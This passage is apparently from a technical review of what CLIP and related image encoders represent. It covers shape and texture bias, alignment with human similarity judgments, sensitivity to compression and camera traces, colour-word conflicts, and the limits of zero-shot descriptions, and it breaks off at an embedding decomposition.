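They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered each one in four ways. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 3 by 3 tiles and shuffled them. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of written category names, which avoided the problem with the icons. The table gives the percentage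 of its original accuracy that each retained:

| | 3 × 3 tiles | 6 × 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision Transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT, another transformer | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP Vision Transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

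Shuffling small tiles of an image leaves most of the texture intact, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should lose little accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the alterations removed the cues to different degrees. Burgert and colleagues found that a filter of nearly the same strength left about 52 percent of the texture, while 6 by 6 shuffling left about 18 percent of the shape. Accuracy might fall further after shuffling simply because shuffling removes more of the cue it targets. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the tiles, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. Comparing models within a column is safer, because every model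 received the same pictures.

On those comparisons, CLIP came closest to people in three of the four columns. In the greyscale column it was second only to EfficientNet, a convolutional network not in the table, which retained 98.7 percent. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on image-text pairs leads a model to prioritize high-level concepts over low-level cues. However, CLIP's lead is small. With small tiles, it retained 75.8 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for DeiT, which learned from class labels. Modern training also more than doubled the ResNet-50's figure without using any language.

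The scoring rule may matter as much as that. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above one half. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable category as the answer, the score of ConvNeXtV2, another convolutional network, rose from 64.7 to 74.8 percent with small tiles. They rescored three models this way, but not CLIP. The choice of photographs also favours easy cases, since most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

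The CLIP model in this experiment may have been fine-tuned on ImageNet, since the checkpoint came from timm, a public library of image models, and Burgert and colleagues scored it over ImageNet's classes. If so, its results were close to people's even after the kind of training that reduces shape bias in the cue-conflict test.

The results of the two tests are consistent with a model that can use both shape and texture. If one cue is missing, the model can still recognise the object from the other. If the cues conflict, its answer can match only one of them, and one might expect a ratio of about three to two. Gavrikov and colleagues likewise find that image encoders produce flexible representations containing both shape and texture. People can also recognise objects without texture, but they rarely choose texture over shape when the two conflict.

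The best cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on satellite and aerial images, and these networks relied much more on texture than networks for everyday objects did. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so a preference for shape would make them harder to recognize.

### From shape to meaning

Even a perfect shape bias wouldn't show that a model responds to meaning. An orange is shaped like a tennis ball, but it is a fruit, like a banana. Asking someone which of the three is the odd one out tests whether they give more weight to shape or to meaning.

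Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used this task to compare people with neural networks. The human data were 4.7 million choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. To get a network's choice, they took its features for three pictures, found the pair with the largest dot product and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out. Their main network was VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They generated 20 million choices for it from 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

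They then looked for a small set of properties that could explain the choices. Each object gets a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, and the weights predict which two objects go together:

$$p(i,j\mid i,j,k)=\frac{\exp(w_i\cdot w_j)}{\exp(w_i\cdot w_j)+\exp(w_i\cdot w_k)+\exp(w_j\cdot w_k)}$$

Suppose there are only two properties, "fruit" and "round", and the orange has weights of 1.5 and 1, the banana 1.5 and 0, and the tennis ball 0 and 1. The dot products are then 2.25 for orange and banana, 1 for orange and ball, and 0 for banana and ball, so the model predicts that the two fruits will be paired 72 percent of the time. If "round" had the larger weights instead, the orange and the ball would be paired 72 percent of the time. Fitting the weights to millions of choices shows which properties most affect those choices.

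Explaining people's choices took 68 properties, and explaining VGG-16's took 70. Two experts looked at the pictures with the highest weights on each property and judged whether it was mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture or unclear. They didn't know which properties came from people and which from a network. They agreed on about 82 percent, and a third judge settled the rest. People's choices depended mostly on semantic properties, such as being food or technology, while VGG-16's depended mostly on visual and mixed ones, such as being round, green or stringy. The properties that seemed to match did so only roughly. For example, VGG-16's nearest equivalent of "animal" also had high weights for cages and mesh, and low weights for some animals.

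CLIP was one of four further networks in the study. Mahner and colleagues found that visual properties still influenced its choices more than they influenced people's, though this visual bias was smaller in CLIP. They note that learning from descriptions of images was evidently not enough to remove it. A check that predicted the properties from word vectors, derived only from text, gave similar results across people and networks, so the finding doesn't depend only on the experts' opinions.

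This classification counts shape, such as roundness or tube-like form, as a visual property. CLIP can therefore favour shape over texture more than other networks do and still organise objects by appearance more than people do. A network's choices in this task also depend on which features have large values, because those contribute most to the dot product. Semantic information carried by features with small values would have little influence, even if a probe could decode it easily.

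*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) fitted linear transformations of network features to human similarity judgments from one dataset. The transformed features agreed substantially better with people's judgments on two other datasets. A linear transformation can't create information, so the original features must have contained much of what people use, but with too little weight. The study also found that a model's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered a good deal. The result for size fits the cue-conflict results, in which larger CLIP models weren't reliably closer to people.

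Objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug, put appearance and kind in more direct conflict. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compares the similarities between CLIP's image embeddings with two simple models, one that groups these objects with animals and one that groups them with ordinary objects. CLIP's similarities correlated almost equally with the two models, at 0.36 and 0.37. By this measure, CLIP places the lookalikes between animals and ordinary objects.

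CLIP recognises the subject of a painting better than its style. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, tested several versions of CLIP on 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel inputs ranked the right summary of a painting first 81.4 percent of the time, but ranked the right style name first only 45.7 percent of the time, although there were far fewer styles than summaries to choose from. Part of this difference comes from the labels, since many of the errors were between related styles, such as Baroque and Rococo, and the summaries mentioned style and period as well as subject. Still, the result suggests that CLIP matches a painting to its description more by what the painting shows than by how the artist painted it.

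### Faint stripes and busy backgrounds

People are insensitive to some low-level properties simply because they can't see them. Vision scientists have measured these limits for decades with striped patterns, so we can check whether image encoders have similar ones. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked 45 models, including many versions of OpenCLIP, using nine tests and no additional training.

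Each test uses pairs of images, such as a plain grey field and the same field with a faint patch of stripes. The encoder turns the two images into feature vectors $F_T$ and $F_R$, and the difference between them is the angle between the vectors as a fraction of half a turn:

$$S_{\text{ac}}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\lVert F_T\rVert\,\lVert F_R\rVert}\right)$$

Identical images have a difference of 0, and images with a cosine similarity of 0.99 have a difference of about 0.045. Six of the tests concern contrast detection, or how faint a pattern can be before it disappears. People need the least contrast to see stripes of medium width and more to see very wide or very fine ones. If an encoder had the same limits, patterns at the human threshold, the lowest contrast people can see, would all produce about the same small difference, whatever their width. Cai, Yin and colleagues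 tested patterns at half to twice the threshold and computed the rank correlation between the contrast, as a multiple of the threshold, and the difference. A correlation of 1 means that the difference always increases as the pattern becomes more visible to people.

OpenCLIP did poorly on detection. Its responses showed no consistent pattern as the stripes changed width or the patch grew larger, although people find larger patches easier to see. In darker images its sensitivity fell faster than people's does. None of the models that Cai, Yin and colleagues examined in detail followed the human curve for stripes of different widths, but DINOv2, a self-supervised model, came closer overall.

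Two further tests measured masking, in which a busy background makes a pattern harder to notice. OpenCLIP's responses were surprisingly similar to people's. As the background's contrast rose, the contrast the pattern needed to be noticed rose at roughly the same rate as it does for people. The similarity was closer when the background was random noise than when it was matching stripes. Some versions of OpenCLIP matched human responses as well as or better than ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure built on models of human vision.

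The last test used patterns that are easy to see. When contrast is high, people judge wide and fine stripes of equal physical contrast to be about equally strong, which helps objects look the same at different distances. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 roughly shared this property, but both responded too weakly to the widest stripes.

Cai, Yin and colleagues suggest that the training images explain these results. Photographs are full of textures on top of other textures but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background. Ordinary image files can't represent many such patterns, because the steps between their brightness levels are often larger than the smallest differences people can see. The researchers had to modify the models to accept finer brightness values before they could run the tests.

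Versions of OpenCLIP varied widely in how closely their sensitivity to contrast matched people's, and the match didn't seem to depend on a version's size or its performance on tasks such as recognition. This mismatch means an encoder may respond to a trace too faint for people to notice, or fail to respond to a pattern that people can just make out.

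## What low-level information can be read from the embeddings, and when does it override content?

An image encoder can respond to differences that people don't notice, including the make of the camera and the settings of the image file. Ramos and colleagues looked for traces of these differences in 47 frozen encoders: 24 contrastive vision-language models (versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), 11 classifiers trained on labelled images, and 12 self-supervised encoders. They tested whether a linear probe could recover the traces and whether the traces could change which images have similar embeddings.

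### Compression, sharpening and resizing

Processing is the easier kind of trace to study, because a researcher can apply it to any photograph. Ramos and colleagues chose four properties and gave each a few possible values:

| Property | Possible values | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | Strength 1 (none), 2 or 4 | 33.3% |
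| Resizing | Original size, half or double the width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos or box | 25% |

At strength $\alpha$, the sharpening filter computes $\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\,\text{blur}(x)$ for an image $x$. This equals $x+(\alpha-1)(x-\text{blur}(x))$, so the filter adds the fine detail that blurring would remove, once at strength 2 and three times at strength 4. For interpolation, each image was enlarged or shrunk by a random amount of up to 20 percent. The amount was the same for all four methods, so the new size did not reveal the method.

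Ramos and colleagues processed each training picture with one randomly chosen value and trained the probe to predict that value from the embedding. They then tested the probe on new pictures processed in every possible way. On ImageNet, the best contrastive models exceeded 80 percent for compression, sharpening and resizing. A contrastive model with a ConvNeXt image encoder did best on all four properties, and the self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

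The probe's 80 percent accuracy on compression is nearly five times chance, even though the settings differ only slightly. The photographs had also been processed before they entered ImageNet, so the probe had to detect the latest step despite any earlier ones.

### Recognising a camera from the edge of a picture

Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr images with their Exif data, the record a camera writes into each file, because no one can change which camera took a photograph afterward. They included at most ten images per user per month, and no photographer appeared in both the training and test data.

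A probe might still predict the camera settings from the subject, since night photographs, for example, often use high light sensitivity. To reduce this problem, Ramos and colleagues blacked out the central 95 percent of each picture, leaving only a frame around the edge. This left too little of the picture for the encoders to recognize ImageNet objects.

The encoders still held information about the camera's manufacturer. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11.1 percent of the time. Every contrastive model exceeded 20 percent, many exceeded 25, and a few exceeded 30. Some of the classifiers trained on labels didn't reach 20 percent, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30. These accuracies are far too low to identify the manufacturer reliably, but they come from a thin strip of pixels.

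These figures are from the revised version of the study. In the conference version, Ramos and colleagues masked 90 percent of each picture and resized and cropped the pictures differently for different encoders. Cropping after masking can cut away part of the visible frame, so some encoders probably received less of the image than others. They found little camera information in SigLIP and the self-supervised encoders. The revised version masks after cropping and uses the same sizes for every encoder, and the differences between the families are smaller. Self-supervised encoders came first on some camera properties. The evidence that contrastive models hold more information than other encoders is therefore stronger for processing than for cameras.

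Probes were more accurate when less of the picture was masked. Ramos and colleagues take this as evidence that subject and camera are correlated. They are probably right, but a larger visible area also contains more pixels with camera traces. They also ran probes on ImageNet-ES, a dataset of ImageNet pictures rephotographed under different camera settings. Probes could identify the settings well above chance from the embeddings of encoders in all three families, but the settings cover a wide range, so some of the differences may be easy to see.

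### When a trace changes the nearest neighbours

The camera's effect on similarity was largest in CLIP, and it extended beyond the closest matches. The share of neighbours from the same type of camera fell only from 70 percent among the ten nearest to 67.6 percent among the fifty nearest.

To rule out the influence of subject matter, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They kept the angle the same and used automatic exposure without flash. They then tested whether each encoder could match a query photograph to its partner among other pictures. In one version, all the other pictures came from the partner's type of camera, so the camera gave none of them an advantage. In the other version, they came from the query's type of camera.

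Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures shared the query's camera type, and the contrastive models dropped the most. One model fell from near-perfect retrieval to below 85 percent, which means that for more than 15 percent of queries it ranked a picture of something else above a nearly identical view of the same scene. Content still decided most cases, even for that model. The phones dated from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier, so the result may reflect the device's age as much as its type.

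Processing can have a similar effect on classification. Ramos and colleagues labelled each ImageNet test picture by its ten nearest training pictures. For iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, they used only the nearest one. They repeated this in five set-ups, which differed in whether the training pictures had the same processing as the test picture. The similarities in the table are invented. Pictures of the right class start at 0.70 and others at 0.66, and matching processing adds 0.06.

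| Processing of the training pictures | Similarity, right class | Similarity, other classes | Effect Ramos and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match the test picture | 0.76 | 0.72 | Baseline |
| None match | 0.70 | 0.66 | Typically slightly below baseline |
| Assigned at random | 0.70 or 0.76 | 0.66 or 0.72 | Typically slightly below baseline |
| Only the right class matches | 0.76 | 0.66 | Accuracy rises in sensitive encoders |
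| Only the other classes match | 0.70 | 0.72 | Accuracy falls in sensitive encoders |

Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Interpolation mostly had no significant effect. The contrastive models were the most sensitive and the self-supervised encoders the least, as one would expect if heavy augmentation removes these traces. Ramos and colleagues give an example of one query to a contrastive ConvNeXt-L, which was among the most affected models. At baseline, four of the query's ten nearest neighbours had the right class. That number rose to eight when only the right class matched the query's compression, and fell to two when only the other classes matched it.

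The invented similarities show why the same trace can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. If all the training pictures match the test picture's processing, or none do, every similarity changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If the processing is random, some pictures of the right class will usually match, and they come first. With six compression settings and ten training pictures of the right class, the chance that none of them matches is about 16 percent, and only then can a picture from another class rank first. But if processing is correlated with class, matching always raises the similarity of pictures from the same class.

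Such correlations can easily arise. Suppose most of an archive's fox photographs came from motion-triggered trail cameras and most of its dog photographs from phones. A phone picture of a fox would then correspond to the table's last row, and its camera would shift its embedding towards those of the dogs. An ordinary robustness test wouldn't reveal the problem, because such tests usually train on clean pictures and test on altered ones, as in the second row. A correlation can also be useful. Ramos and colleagues suspect that traces of this kind help CLIP's embeddings distinguish real photographs from generated ones.

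### Compression in zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification compares a picture with texts, which have no compression setting to match. A trace can change the label only if it moves the image embedding along a read-out direction. Chen, Namboodiri and Padget (2023), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression*, measured how much compression affects the labels. They used one fixed prompt and two datasets with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and tested all nine of OpenAI's CLIP image encoders. The table gives average precision in percent for three of them:

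| Image encoder | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, quality 75 | CIFAR-10, quality 25 | STL-10, original | STL-10, quality 75 | STL-10, quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.4 | 54.6 | 35.6 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88.3 | 72.1 | 47.6 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.4 | 86.0 | 61.3 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.9 |

The losses surprised Chen and colleagues, since CLIP's 400 million training images must have included many levels of compression. The difference between the datasets probably comes from picture size. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, so it is only four blocks across, and enlarging it to CLIP's input size makes each block 56 pixels wide. An STL-10 picture is 96 pixels wide, so its blocks are only about 19 pixels wide after enlargement. The large losses on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence about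 ordinary photographs, and the STL-10 results are a better guide.

Lowering image quality can change a label from correct to wrong, or the reverse. In one example from Chen and colleagues, ViT-B/32 labelled a truck correctly at quality 75, as an automobile at quality 50 and as a ship at quality 25. It labelled a picture of a ship as an automobile until quality 25, when the label became correct.

Other kinds of damage can reduce accuracy more. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects. Accuracy was 67.0 percent on the original pictures and averaged 23.1 percent on the corrupted ones, ranging from about 6 to 55 percent by corruption type. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that accuracy falls as a corruption becomes more severe, for both convolutional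 and transformer encoders.

These losses and the changes in nearest neighbours have different causes. At quality 75 to 95, the content is still easy to recognise, but a trace competes with it. Strong noise or compression can destroy the content. Adachi and colleagues found that the embeddings of corrupted pictures spread out less evenly, which they interpret as a loss of information about the input, and a prompt cannot restore information that the embedding has lost.

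They also tried naming the damage in the prompt, as in "a photo of a dog corrupted by noise". This didn't help, and average accuracy was 22.7 percent. Adachi and colleagues conclude that CLIP doesn't represent words about image quality well enough. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the same phrase went into every class text. If the phrase adds a vector $d$ to each class embedding, then

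$$u\cdot(w_c+d)-u\cdot(w_k+d)=u\cdot(w_c-w_k)$$

and the comparison between any two classes stays the same, however well CLIP represents the word "noise". Real text encoders don't add phrases so neatly, but we should still expect most of the effect to cancel. Asking CLIP to choose between names of corruptions is a fairer test, and Adachi and colleagues did this as well.

### Colour against written words

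Captions often mention colour, unlike compression, so text prompts should be able to identify the colours in an image. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) tested this by having CLIP choose among eleven colour names for 440,000 computer-generated pictures, each showing a single coloured shape on a plain background.

When both the shape and the background had a hue, the wording of the prompt largely determined which colour CLIP named. With "The color of the object is" followed by each colour name, CLIP named the shape's colour 83 percent of the time. With "background" in place of "object", it named the background's colour 81 percent of the time. The image embeddings were the same in both cases, so they must have contained both colours and some information about where each belonged.

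When the shape was white, grey or black and the background had a hue, the object prompt was right only 0.15 percent of the time, and CLIP almost always named the background's colour instead. When neither the shape nor the background had a hue, the same prompt was right 74 percent of the time. CLIP can therefore connect a grey shape with the word "grey", but the connection is too weak to determine the answer when the background has a hue. Arias and colleagues suggest that this is because white, grey and black often appear as backgrounds in training pictures.

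Written words compete with colour even more strongly. In the Stroop test from psychology, people see a colour name printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. When Arias and colleagues gave CLIP a version on a white background, it named the colour of the letters in 17 percent of cases and the written colour in 81 percent.

In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ten colour names in ten inks. They scored each picture against two separate sets of texts, one about the word and one about the ink. On the 90 pictures where the word and ink differed, CLIP identified the word in 97.8 percent and the ink in 20.0 percent. SigLIP-2, a newer contrastive model, identified every word but only 5 to 6 percent of the inks.

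When scrambled letters replaced the words, with the same ink, font and position, CLIP now named the ink colour about 78 percent of the time. The prompts about ink can therefore pick out its colour when no real word competes with it. Lowering the contrast between letters and background, which makes the word harder to read, also made CLIP name the ink colour more often.

To see why the word usually outweighs the ink colour, Teker and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all pictures that shared a word, and of all pictures that shared an ink colour. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors, which were also very similar to one another (average cosine 0.79). They then edited individual image embeddings by subtracting one colour's word or ink vector and adding another's. Swapping the word vector made the embedding more similar to the new word's text than to the old word's in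 every case, but swapping the ink vector had the equivalent effect in only 37 percent of cases.

This supports their view that CLIP represents words more strongly than ink colour. The editing experiment may exaggerate the difference, though, because its averages may miss part of the colour information, as Teker and colleagues acknowledge. A text such as "The text is written in red color" may also match the printed word RED, so the failure may come partly from the text and not only from the image embedding.

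In these pictures, the written word is part of the content and the ink is closer to a surface property, so content overrides a low-level cue. In the experiments with matched compression, the low-level cue could override content. The outcome depends on how strongly the embedding represents each property and on what the embedding is compared with.

### Why a probe succeeds where a description fails

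A 2025 study by Anis, Ali and Sarfraz, *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, seems to contradict the evidence from probes. They altered captioned photographs with 24 transformations, including rotation, blur, noise, and changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, and concluded that CLIP and SigLIP don't understand such changes.

The experiments compared similarities between pictures and texts in three ways. Here $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the embeddings of the original and altered picture, $v_0$ is the embedding of its ordinary caption, and $v_1$ is the embedding of that caption with a description such as "this image has decreased sharpness" added.

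- In one experiment, a model was correct if the longer caption was closer to the changed picture than to the original, so that $u_1\cdot v_1>u_0\cdot v_1$. The models managed this 41 to 47 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.
- In another, the longer caption had to be closer to the changed picture than the ordinary caption was, so that $u_1\cdot v_1>u_1\cdot v_0$. CLIP models scored 98 percent or more, and the two SigLIP models 64 and 47 percent.
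- In the last, the models had to pick the right description from 27, without any caption. They were right 2.8 to 3.6 percent of the time, and guessing would give 3.7.

The scores below 50 percent are less puzzling than they look. Most of each caption describes the scene, and blurring or rotating a picture can make the scene harder to recognise. That lowers the similarity to the caption, and a few words about blur may not make up for it. The high CLIP scores have a different problem. CLIP may give the longer caption a higher similarity whether or not anyone has changed the picture, and the experiment had no unchanged pictures for comparison. Using all four similarities would remove both problems:

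$$(u_1\cdot v_1-u_1\cdot v_0)-(u_0\cdot v_1-u_0\cdot v_0)=(u_1-u_0)\cdot(v_1-v_0)$$

The right-hand side is positive only if the change to the picture and the change to the caption move their embeddings in similar directions.

The test with 27 descriptions comes closest to the probe experiments, since zero-shot prompts are themselves a kind of linear probe, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) points out. The two experiments differ in the source of the weights and in the changes to the pictures:

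| | Ramos and colleagues | Anis and colleagues, 27 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Training on labelled image embeddings | Embeddings of written descriptions |
| Changes to the pictures | Compression, sharpening, resizing, interpolation | Rotation, flips, colour, brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur, noise and others |
| Best results | Above 80 percent for three of four properties | About the same as guessing |

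This suggests that the image embedding contains the information, but the embeddings of ordinary descriptions don't point in the directions that encode it, which would explain the apparent contradiction. In the extreme case, blur would move image embeddings only in directions orthogonal to all the text embeddings, so no description could be used to detect it.

A weaker mismatch could also produce the result. Suppose the text "a rotated image" has a similarity of 0.25 with every picture, while "a blurred image" has 0.20 with sharp pictures and 0.22 with blurred ones. The second text's similarity rises with blur, but the model always picks the first text. A linear probe can correct this imbalance by learning a constant for each class, but zero-shot classification can't. Anis and colleagues found that accuracy was zero for most transformations, which fits a model that picks the same few descriptions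 for almost every picture.

According to *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026), CLIP's embeddings do little to separate pictures by shot size or camera angle, but a learned transformation of the embeddings arranges pictures by shot size. The transformation has no access to the original picture, so the embedding must already have contained this information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes a similar gap for content. CLIP can confuse which shape has which colour when it matches a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle with captions, but the image embeddings alone don't have this problem.

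Other work shows that ordinary text can sometimes identify damage to an image. *VL-UR* (2025), a system for restoring photographs taken in bad weather, uses CLIP with prompts such as "The image has haze degradation" to decide what needs correcting. These are favourable cases, because people mention haze, rain and snow in captions. *Vision-Language Controlled Deep Unfolding for Joint Medical Image Restoration and Segmentation* (2026) states that the original CLIP performs well at recognising damage in natural images, but not in medical ones. For medical images, it kept the text encoder frozen and trained the image encoder to match fixed descriptions of noise, blur and similar faults. The success of that training doesn't show whether the original embeddings lacked the information or held it in a direction that the descriptions missed.

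The embedding may contain little information about some transformations. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) found that horizontal flips and changes in brightness and contrast moved CLIP's embeddings only slightly, while blur, noise and random colour changes moved them more. A probe can still detect a small shift if it is consistent, so the embedding may still contain information about brightness and contrast, but this finding makes that less certain.

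The explanation is therefore well supported for compression, sharpening and resizing, where probes have found the information. It remains a conjecture for rotation, brightness and contrast, which Ramos and colleagues didn't test. Training probes on the pictures that Anis and colleagues used would help show whether it holds there too, as would learned text prompts.

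## What kind of meaning does CLIP encode, and which parts of the network carry it?

CLIP often fails to match pictures to ordinary descriptions of their blur or rotation, and it can also fail with descriptions of their subject's visible details. It is good at matching a photograph of a dog to the name of its breed, but much worse at matching it to a description of the dog's ears and coat. Recognising kinds of object, details, actions and relations are separate abilities, so a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

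### Names and visual details

*Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP's accuracy with prompts that contain only a class name and prompts that contain only visual features a language model listed for the class, such as "a red beak and striped wings". On a dataset of pet breeds, CLIP classified 88 percent of images correctly with names alone and 15 percent with features alone. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, the averages were 78.2 and 24.3 percent.

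They also combined names with features, including features from other classes, and counted an answer as correct only if both parts belonged to the picture's class. Accuracy fell to 5 percent on pets and 1 percent on cars. These figures probably understate CLIP's ability. If "floppy ears" came from the list for basset hounds, choosing "a beagle with floppy ears" for a picture of a beagle would count as a mistake, even though the description is true. The 15 percent figure calls for similar caution, because a fluffy tail fits many breeds and the study didn't compare CLIP with people.

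The similarity scores show the same pattern as the accuracies. Most scores were between 18 and 27 on the study's scale. Replacing the right class name with a wrong one lowered the score by 5.91 on average, while replacing the right feature with one from another class lowered it by only 0.23. For flowers, the wrong features scored slightly higher than the right ones.

But the image encoder can recognise some of these details. When Xue and colleagues gave it random crops of a picture, its embeddings matched descriptions of local features better. A bird's beak seems to have little influence on the embedding when the picture shows the whole bird, but it becomes the main subject when it fills the frame.

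### Descriptions with the highest similarity

Testing descriptions that people or language models happen to write could miss the ones that suit CLIP best. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, searched for these by training a language model, Mistral-7B, with reinforcement learning. For a description $d$ of class $c$, the reward was

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\gamma\cos(u_x,v_d)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

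where $D_c$ is a set of images of the class, $u_x$ and $v_d$ are the image and text embeddings, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The KL term measures how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour, and subtracting it discourages gibberish. The trained model then answered 25 questions about each class, which gave 25 descriptions per class.

They repeated this for seven contrastive models on six datasets. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the new descriptions gave higher accuracy than the usual 80 generic templates, and they analysed only those. ChatGPT judged whether each description contained any information about the class and, if so, whether any of it concerned appearance. It agreed with the researchers' own judgments 86 and 88 percent of the time. The table shows the results for CLIP, with the last column calculated from the other two:

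| Dataset | Informative descriptions | Informative ones that mention appearance | Share of all descriptions that mention appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.5% | 64.0% | 53% |
| Pets | 61.7% | 54.8% | 34% |
| Flowers | 55.3% | 36.3% | 20% |
| Dogs | 49.0% | 33.5% | 16% |
| Aircraft | 57.8% | 10.2% | 6% |

The other informative descriptions gave facts such as where a plant grows. For flowers, these led to 73.5 percent accuracy, compared with 66.9 percent for descriptions of appearance and 63.3 percent for the generic templates. For birds, descriptions of appearance did better, with 53.4 percent accuracy compared with 50.4 percent.

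Esfandiarpoor and colleagues conclude that vision-language models rely heavily on non-visual information to represent visual concepts, but we probably learn more from their result about the text embeddings than about what CLIP extracts from an image. An image encoder can't detect that a plant is native to Europe, so including such details in the prompt more likely helps the text encoder, for example by making clear that a "lenten rose" is a plant, or by making the prompt resemble the captions that usually accompany such pictures.

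Descriptions with no information about the class often helped too. In 10 of the 33 combinations, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative. In 16 of the other 23, the uninformative descriptions raised accuracy considerably on their own. CLIP's accuracy on flowers was 72.2 percent with the uninformative descriptions and 73.8 percent with the informative ones.

A single uninformative phrase had a much smaller effect. SigLIP's descriptions often resembled website text, so the researchers added "Click to enlarge" to an ordinary prompt. On dog breeds, SigLIP's accuracy rose from 77.2 to 78.2 percent, while CLIP's fell from 58.5 to 58.3. A phrase shared by every class mostly cancels out, as with "corrupted by noise", whereas the generated descriptions differed between classes.

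### Actions, word order and written words

Captions also describe who is doing what. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) tested a CLIP ViT-L/14 on SVO-Probes, a dataset that pairs each caption with a matching picture and one that differs in the subject, verb or object. CLIP gave the matching picture the higher score 86.9 percent of the time when the subject differed, 88.8 percent when the object differed and 81.5 percent when the verb differed. Guessing would give 50 percent, so CLIP recognised actions fairly well, though less well than subjects and objects.

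They also describe CLIP as a bag-of-words model, meaning that it responds to the words in a caption but hardly to their order. Their own evidence is weak. They found that matching and non-matching pictures had overlapping scores, but the non-matching pictures shared two of the caption's three elements, so some overlap was inevitable. A better test compares captions such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". Winoground (2022) built a benchmark from pairs of captions that use the same words in different orders, and concluded that the models of that time lacked compositional reasoning.

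CLIP's confusion over the orange square and blue triangle arose in matching pictures with texts, not in the image embeddings, but confusion over who is chasing whom may have a different source. The Winoground results are too old to settle how well newer contrastive models handle word order.

Castro and colleagues found that caption length also affects CLIP's scores. A wrong six-word caption could score as high as a correct three-word one. Length may therefore also explain why CLIP favoured the longer captions in the study by Anis and colleagues.

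*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes pictures in which CLIP chose the label written over an object instead of the object's own label. The paper's decoder, which was trained to generate pictures from CLIP's image embeddings, never produced a picture of an iPod, even when CLIP gave the label "iPod" a very high probability. The written word therefore determined the label without making the embedding resemble that of an actual iPod.

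### An embedding as a sum over attention heads

To find out where these different kinds of information come from, we can split an image embedding into parts. A Vision Transformer keeps a vector for each patch of the image, plus one for a class token, which becomes the output. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. First, its attention heads work in parallel, each adding a weighted sum of information from the patches. Then a small network called an MLP adds its own contribution.

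The final class-token vector is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything the layers added. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the image embedding as

$$u=Pz_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}+\sum_{l}m_l$$

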